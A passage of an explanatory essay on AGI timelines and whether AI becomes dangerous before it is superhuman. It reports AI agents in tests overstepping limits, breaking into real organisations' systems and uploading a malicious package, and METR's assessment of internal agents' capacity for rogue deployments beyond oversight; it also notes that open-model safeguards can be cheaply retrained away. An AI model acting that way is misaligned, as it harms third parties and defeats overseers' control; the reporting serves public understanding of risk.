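### What 2050 means as a probability

The experts gave 2050 on the assumption that general AI comes before 2100, and the median expert put an 80% chance on that. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

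or 40%. The same sum turns the experts' 25% by 2039 into 20%, and their 75% by 2065 into 60%. The overall chance reaches one half at around 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This is only rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" clearly overstates what the panel said. On these figures there is a 40% chance that general AI comes after 2065 or never.

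The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their date was slightly earlier, 2047. In the 2022 tournament they had been the group more doubtful about progress in AI.

An AI nearly reached one of the panel's short-range forecasts before the survey closed. Panelists predicted the longest METR time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, this time at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey's deadline, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

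Much of this apparently very fast progress had already happened. According to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, Anthropic had deployed Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and announced it on 7 April, two weeks before the survey opened. So the panelists were partly forecasting a measurement that METR had not yet published.

### Standing forecasts side by side

Other forecasters predict different milestones. About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their median was April 2030. To count, a single system must pass several tests, including a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. A play-money market on Manifold with the same title and rules has shown an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, so a few very late guesses can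 make it years later than the median.

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. People take him seriously partly because of his 2021 blog post forecasting the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post garbled in places but "basically reasonable" as history. In November 2026 his group published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Later that month he appeared on a podcast to debate Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and a well-informed sceptic about early dates. Patel (2026) summarises the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

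Heads of AI companies tend to give a date without a range. The Free Press Journal article *"It's Soon"* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects general AI within two to three years.

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Central estimate | Range or other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
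| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | As for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance that it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and several other tests | April 2030 | No current range |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody deliberately slows progress | No single date | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
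| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No range |
| Toby Ord, early 2026 | AI could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation of work | 2040 | 20% before 2029 for AI more competent than any human expert |

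Some of these forecasts could be right at the same time because they date different events. RAND's review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may not disagree. The AI Futures Project forecasts what could exist in a laboratory if nobody slows down, whereas LEAP's criteria require an affordable product and a majority vote.

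Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. According to Patel, they agreed that this was not a huge difference and that the world needs a plan at either figure. Erdil's median for full automation is still 14 years away, but he has changed his forecast too. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045 when Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*.

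The company leaders' dates are the hardest to assess. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out a precise version of the prediction before judging it. Under that version, it puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%.

### Grace's surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, whose objections to the case for existential risk came up earlier, also led the largest surveys of AI researchers. Her team asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, 738 people responded, and in 2023, 2,778 did. The median answer was 2060 in the first survey and 2047 in the second.

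A shift of 13 years in a little over one year is very large. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, which probably explains much of it. But researchers in the field already knew how language models worked, so their estimate was never very firm if it moved this far after two product launches.

Grace's team also asked other researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 answer was 69 years later than the answer about tasks in the same survey.

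That gap makes no sense if the answers are taken literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but both groups were random samples of the same profession. RAND's review, which language models largely drafted and RAND's staff checked, attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment. That explanation probably fails, because Grace's team had told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A simpler explanation is that "every task" brings to mind a long list of small jobs, while "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a head teacher.

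Rewording a question without changing the definition also moved the answers, by 10 to 15 years, so the 2047 figure is poor evidence of when general AI will arrive. Both medians moved earlier between surveys, and that shift is better evidence because Grace's team used the same wording both times.

### Why every method is weak

Surveys of AI researchers may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI, since optimists may be more likely to work on it. Because general AI hasn't arrived, respondents have no record of predicting it, and nobody can check whose judgement to trust.

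Metaculus and the prediction markets update faster than annual surveys, and the Metaculus crowd has a good record on short-term questions. RAND doubts that this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. A market needs a checkable definition, which is usually narrower and easier to meet than general AI as most people imagine it, so market dates for general AI are probably too early. Few people want to tie up money until 2050, so a wealthy investor in AI could move the price fairly cheaply.

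Readers can at least see the assumptions in models based on computing power, such as Cotra's. RAND wants independent teams to challenge those assumptions, as happens in climate science, and to compare the models' predictions with actual outcomes. Right now, the few people who build the influential models also do most of the revising.

RAND finds it somewhat reassuring that surveys, markets and forecasting models have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but survey respondents read about the models, and modellers watch the same new AI systems as everyone else.

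### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project is unusually open about changing its mind. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how superhuman AI arrives. Many readers took the title as a prediction. In November the project added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year at publication, and that its median dates were somewhat later.

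A forecaster's most likely year can differ from their median. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top experts was 2028 as of early 2026, while his median was 2030. He put only a 27% chance on its arriving by 2028.

His co-author Eli Lifland moved his forecast further. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) lists Lifland's medians up to January 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves them about a year and a half earlier. The table compares them with the Metaculus median for Barnett's (2020) general-AI question.

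| Date of forecast | Lifland: AI as good as top experts | Metaculus: first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 2031 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | |
| October–November 2025 | 2035 | October 2033 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | About 2033 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | |
| November–December 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 (range across the group) | April 2030 |

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was about 2070. By February 2025, it had fallen to April 2030. It then moved more than three years further out before returning to April 2030. That date was about five years away in February 2025 and is now less than three and a half years away.

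The group's reasons for changing its forecasts matter more than the direction of the changes. In December 2025 its new *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to help less with AI research before that point. By April 2026, after the group had seen several strong new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, group member Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was overconfident.

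Then came METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra. That works out at a speed-up from AI of

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In 2025 the group had moved its dates later because it expected this effect to be small. Even the most aggressive version of its August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, and one of them keeps the August model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's figure. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and it happens, that is a reason to doubt the model as well as to change the date. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

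### What the reversals imply

Changing direction isn't a sign of bad forecasting in itself. If forecasters could tell that they would move earlier next year, they should move earlier now, so good forecasts ought to wander unpredictably. There is even a limit on how much they should wander. Suppose someone gives an event a probability p and revises it as news comes in. If they handle the news correctly, the squares of all their changes, up to the day the answer is known, should add up on average to

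p × (1 − p)

In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance of AI as good as top experts before the American presidential term ends in January 2029. By late November he gave more than 50% to something very similar. The square of that 22-point change is about 0.05, and the limit on the total of such squares is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. One change of that size is reasonable. Four would reach the limit, and a forecaster who kept moving back and forth that far until 2029 would probably be overreacting to each piece of news.

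None of these medians was a reliable basis for planning over the two years. Lifland's moved by about four years during 2025, largely because the group corrected its old model and then built a new one, so any date he gave was accurate to within several years at best.

The forecast changes of November 2026 also rest on overlapping evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that within three months he went from expecting superintelligence to take "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030, and cites METR's findings as part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a safety researcher, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Because much of the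 evidence comes from one study of one company, several prominent people changing their minds in one month is weaker evidence than it appears.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, while most people who expect late dates doubt that an excellent AI researcher would lead to an AI that is excellent at everything. That step may need data from fields where nobody has collected it.

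Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, which he finds hard to believe. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older model, but it does suggest that the 12-fold figure describes people's most productive periods rather than their usual work.

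In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and many others should have reacted months earlier, because the companies had been saying the same thing.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord advises holding broad timelines partly because very capable people have studied the question for years, know each other's arguments and still disagree. To settle on a narrow range of dates, you have to believe that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. If they are as well informed as you are, their judgment will be better than yours about half the time. Many also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

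He also argues that the forecasters themselves have wide ranges, including those known for early dates. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI as good as top experts ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and got a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. In 2023 Epoch AI collected leading forecasts of transformative AI, and every one had at least 50 years between its 10% date and its 90% date.

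Ord's own 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years. He thinks much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. For example, someone who says AI might transform the world within a few years and someone who says it will more likely take 10 or 20 are both right on Ord's distribution.

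Kokotajlo is a weaker example of a wide range than he was when Ord wrote. He now puts more than half of his probability before 2029, so new evidence has considerably narrowed at least one expert's range. Ord would presumably answer that Kokotajlo still puts almost half on 2029 or later, and that his range could widen again as quickly as it shrank.

### Objections to a very wide range

Averaging forecasts can hide real evidence. Giving Kokotajlo and Erdil equal weight puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 35%, a figure neither of them believes. If METR's staff have seen confidential data that should settle the matter, averaging their view with those of people who haven't makes the forecast worse. But METR's researchers remained uncertain after seeing the data.

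It is also unclear whose opinions belong in the average. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance of general AI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Including such views barely changes an average of probabilities, but treating the commenter as an equal of other forecasters would mean taking seriously a level of confidence that nobody's record on AI could justify.

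We can score Ord's range of 3 to 100 years because he attaches probabilities to the years. John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" had none and was nearly impossible to refute. Ord puts about 10% on arrival in the first three years, to early 2029, and Kokotajlo puts more than 50% on arrival by then. A standard penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If AI of this kind has arrived by early 2029, Ord's penalty is 0.81 and Kokotajlo's is below 0.25. If it hasn't, Ord's is 0.01 and Kokotajlo's is above 0.25. Their definitions differ slightly, but Ord's wide range would clearly score worse if the AI arrived by then. Nobody can test the distant part of his range soon, and few people now alive will see the end of the hundred years.

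The surveys' age is a more serious problem. The researchers Grace surveyed answered in 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. In a 2025 round of LEAP, a quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one the next year. The panel does update, but slowly. On a ten-level scale, the average expert's rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose by only 0.2 of a level in nine months. The panel gave its 2050 date for general AI before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so its next date may well be earlier.

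These are good reasons to give the panel less weight, but the range should still include late dates. If a planner gives the LEAP experts only a quarter of the weight and assumes that everybody else rules out any date after 2065, the experts' 40% for later or never still leaves a 10% chance overall. Similarly, if a quarter of the weight goes to the AI Futures Project's lowest figure, a 35% chance before 2028, the overall chance is about 9% even if everybody else rules out a date that early. An 80% range that gives weight to both groups therefore runs from about the beginning of 2028 to at least 2065.

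## Could AI become dangerous before it is superhuman?

A range from 2028 to 2065 is a forecast of when general AI will arrive. A government that wants to be ready before AI can do great harm needs a forecast of when AI will become that dangerous. That date is probably earlier, because an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to do great harm.

### An argument about order

AI could become dangerous before it is superhuman, because great harm requires only some of the abilities that general superiority requires. A superhuman AI could presumably break into a hospital's computers and talk a bank clerk into making a payment. But an AI that could do only these two things would not be superhuman, and might be hopeless at drafting a contract or designing a bridge. AI would therefore have all the abilities needed for great harm by the time it became generally superior to humans, and could have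 them sooner.

They will probably arrive earlier. Suppose general superiority takes n abilities, which arrive one at a time, and a certain kind of attack takes k of them. The attack becomes possible first unless the very last ability to arrive is one of the k. If each ability is equally likely to come last, the chance that the attack becomes possible first is

1 − k/n

which is 80% if n is 20 and k is 4. Several kinds of attack could do great harm, and only one has to become possible early, so the overall chance is usually higher.

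The argument shows only that the attack would become possible before general superiority. The gap could be twenty years or a week. Some abilities may also be more likely than others to come last. If the hardest ability for AI to acquire is working reliably for months while people try to stop it, and a serious attack requires that ability, the attack and general superiority may become possible at almost the same time.

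When a person does part of the work, the AI needs to supply only what that person lacks. A trained chemist who wants to make a weapon already has hands, a laboratory and years of practice, and may lack only one piece of knowledge. In that case k is 1, which is why the argument works best for misuse.

AI's uneven progress is another reason to think it could become dangerous before it is superhuman overall. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if the unevenness continues, the first risks to whole societies should come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Turchin and Denkenberger made a similar point years before ChatGPT in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted several dozen ways AI could end civilisation by how capable the AI would have to be, and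 thought that a narrow system might surpass people at finding flaws in software or writing fraudulent emails without understanding much else. They also doubted that methods for controlling a superintelligence would work on narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who use it. If they are right, even a complete solution to the problem of controlling a superintelligence would not remove the earlier danger from narrow AI.

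### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Biology is the standard example of early danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to estimate the risk. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain levels of ability, or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

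The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some of the other abilities in the survey raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

An annual risk of 1.5% may sound small, but it accumulates. If it stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be

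1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

compared with about 3% at the original rate.

The experts thought two measures together could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their median forecast of the risk rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards much harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

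That estimate depends on the strongest models staying closed, meaning that their developers don't publish the files needed to run and alter them. Safeguards on open models are easy to remove. The physicist Michael Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that an open model could be retrained for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Good safeguards on closed models may therefore help only until open models catch up. Screening DNA orders, by contrast, works whichever model the customer used.

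Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The forecasters had again underestimated AI's performance on a test, and in this case an early result was thought to mean greater danger.

This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. Later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts about almost the same event in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as before. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups were different and some of the second group may not have known about o3. But people seem to have found the test result more alarming when it was hypothetical than after it happened. Perhaps they no longer believed that getting good answers about virology is enough to enable someone to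 do it.

### What happened at the laboratory bench

By then, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had tested that belief directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to work alone on tasks that model parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual filters on dangerous requests.

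Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Participants with AI asked it an average of 23 questions a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

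With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Some results suggested modest help. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis added after the researchers saw the data estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that interval also included no effect.

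AI helped far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The most likely reason for the difference is that untrained people in biology often lack skill, while a chatbot mostly supplies knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for running a pilot study at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

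Forecasters had expected AI to be much more useful in the laboratory. Before the results came out, the 77 people in the institute's later survey predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16%. Many of the same kinds of people have underestimated AI's examination scores for years, yet they seem to overestimate how much its answers will help.

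When the institute showed these forecasters the results, their median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They didn't expect such a result soon, and predicted success rates with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

These trials are reassuring about novices using the chatbots of 2025. They are much less informative about trained biologists, who already have the skill, or about newer systems. In Zhang's study the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the way novices used the models was part of what limited their results. An AI agent that plans the work and runs specialised biological software by itself would remove some of that limitation, though somebody would still have to do the bench work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI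 Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry's safety body, warns that combining agents with these tools may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. Its assessment is preliminary and contains no trial like the one with the 153 novices.

AI companies have acted on weaker evidence than a trial would give. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Two months later OpenAI, also as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. In October 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had since seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement, which gives no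 figures to compare with those of Hong and colleagues.

Anthropic's formal ratings are less alarming. Its August 2026 risk report put no category above "low", according to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But the rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse after the company disclosed that one of its filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The added risk came from an ordinary oversight rather than a more capable model, so a forecast of AI's abilities would not have predicted it.

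### Cheap attacks and reckless agents

An AI can act on an ability much faster in computing than in biology, because computing requires no laboratory work. One that can work out how to break into a network can usually go on and do it.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency found nothing new in the attacks themselves, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

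That finding is good evidence against the idea that AI has already made computer networks indefensible. It also supports the claim about early danger, because making attacks cheaper was enough to cause a national rise in them, without superhuman AI or even a new technique. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 lets one through when there are 100 attacks and ten when there are 1,000. Real defences often do better, since one software update can stop every copy of the same attack, but only for organisations that install it.

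Some worrying break-ins this year were accidents during tests of AI models. Developers routinely test how well their models can hack by switching off the usual safeguards and having them break into simulated networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such tests in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

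Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January, which staff found only in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Discovering months later that a reckless agent broke into a computer does little to help the computer's owner.

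A separate test makes it hard to blame the incidents on the faulty setup. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had at first told Congress in a letter that the incidents involving the faulty setup were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration. It later walked the letter back, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has agreed the matter could have been handled better.

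By the end of August, Anthropic had given a fuller explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It blamed a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. An OpenAI agent under test also hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

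These models were carrying out tasks, not trying to take over anything. They were skilled enough to do damage and gave too little weight to whose computers they were using. Misalignment of this kind doesn't require a long-term plan, so it can become dangerous earlier than the scheming machine of the classic arguments. However, the damage was small, and a model hardened for public release would have faced more safeguards.

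### How close are today's agents to escaping control?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they monitored them. METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission.

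METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one robust, so a company that investigated seriously could probably have shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. Its findings may also be slightly too favorable, because METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solid enough nor relevant enough to its main assessment. Any company could also have dropped out of the exercise without the public knowing.

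In October, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

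This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto it, though it asked for no redactions. Even so, its finding deserves more attention than any other in this area. Good safeguards can keep risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low because models are weak, it will stay low only until they get stronger, and Anthropic and its competitors are spending enormous sums to strengthen them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its analysis, that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

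Researchers can't yet say how much stronger the models would have to be. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has given a model better aims or only taught it to do well on those tests. When companies call the risk "low" in these reports, they are therefore giving an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and the true risk could be lower or higher.

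### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that advanced AI would give to whoever or whatever directs it, and he thinks too much of the debate concerns whether AI will escape control. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could kill most or all of humanity and is cheap and easy to make. Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such recipes exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". If it is true, an AI that greatly speeds up science might uncover in a few years a recipe that would otherwise have taken centuries to find.

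The argument runs as follows:

1. Deep knowledge of nature has good and bad uses that nobody can fully separate. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and helped to produce nuclear weapons.
2. People want AI that discovers as much as possible, because the benefits are immense.
3. Some developers can make their AI refuse dangerous requests, but armies, idealists and criminals will want versions that don't refuse.
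4. Sooner or later somebody who wants to cause ruin, or who wants power badly enough to risk it, will have access to one of those versions.

Making AI obedient doesn't help much here, because someone could tell an obedient AI to find dangerous knowledge. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work makes matters worse, because it makes AI a better product, which brings in more money and speeds up the discovery of that knowledge. He doesn't deny that AI might go rogue, but he thinks the world would be in trouble even if it didn't.

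His examples show how uncertain the first step is. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which some scientists believe would evade the immune defences of most living things. Another comes from Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought there was a bomb design so simple that he refused to describe it. At least two people later worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is still hard to get.

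Both examples can also support a more hopeful view. Scientists working towards mirror life saw the danger, published a warning and gave up the work. Taylor's bomb has gone unbuilt for half a century because building it takes more than knowledge. Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is that societies have always dealt with new dangers as they came up, and will have AI to help them do it. He expects that approach to work well for a while, but worries that it depends on dangers arriving slowly enough for institutions to react. Experts have been badly surprised before. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen, and the fallout caused deaths and a diplomatic crisis (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*).

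Nielsen's argument assumes that superhuman AI already exists, so it can't show by itself that danger comes earlier. But part of it also applies to weaker AI, because finding a dangerous technology takes scientific ability, not the ability to run a company, win an election or do most people's jobs. An AI scientist could therefore find one while well short of superhuman in other areas. However, AI's great discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check each step in minutes. A new weapon would have to work in the physical world, and somebody would have to run the experiments. AI also can't find a recipe for ruin if none exists, and nobody knows whether one does.

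### Harm, catastrophe and extinction

Much of the evidence so far concerns harm far less severe than a catastrophe. The table shows what each route has produced as of December 2026 and what would still be needed for greater harm.

| Route | Serious harm | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps people make pathogens | No known epidemic. Forecasts of 0.2% to 1.5% a year for 100,000 deaths | A far deadlier pathogen, and success in making and releasing it | It would also have to reach people who had isolated themselves |
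| Cheap automated hacking | A marked rise in attacks | Long failures of power, water or food supplies in many countries, or a war | No clear path without other weapons |
| Reckless agents | Break-ins at real organisations during tests | Agents in charge of dangerous physical systems | Agents that keep going after people try to stop them |
| New dangerous technologies | None known | A cheap technology of mass killing that nature happens to allow | The same, with no refuge or defence |

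An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be terrible, but it would kill only about one person in 80,000. The forecasting tournament of 2022 counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed one in ten, 8,000 times as many. Somebody could therefore accept every number in the biology surveys and still think an AI catastrophe on that scale very unlikely. The two risks aren't completely separate, though, because an epidemic that has killed 100,000 people can keep spreading.

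The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best real case of a group trying to kill people on a huge scale. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It had money, expertise and the poison itself, but it still had to deliver the poison, and no chatbot could have solved that problem completely. But the cult also made mistakes that a patient expert adviser might have caught, and Nielsen fears that AI will increase the supply of what he calls "apocalyptic competence".

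Defenders will have AI too, but whether this offsets the added danger depends on the field. A software company can send a fix to a million machines overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to billions of people. AI-aided defence should therefore keep up with threats much better in computing than in biology, which has to rely more on prevention.

The argument about order is weakest for extinction. To meet the conditions that Michael Vermeer's team at RAND listed, an AI would need most of the abilities of a superhuman one. This means k is close to n, and an AI is unlikely to have the complete dangerous set well before it reaches general superiority. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that AI can do serious harm early, but they add very little to the case that it could kill everyone early.

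### Which date matters?

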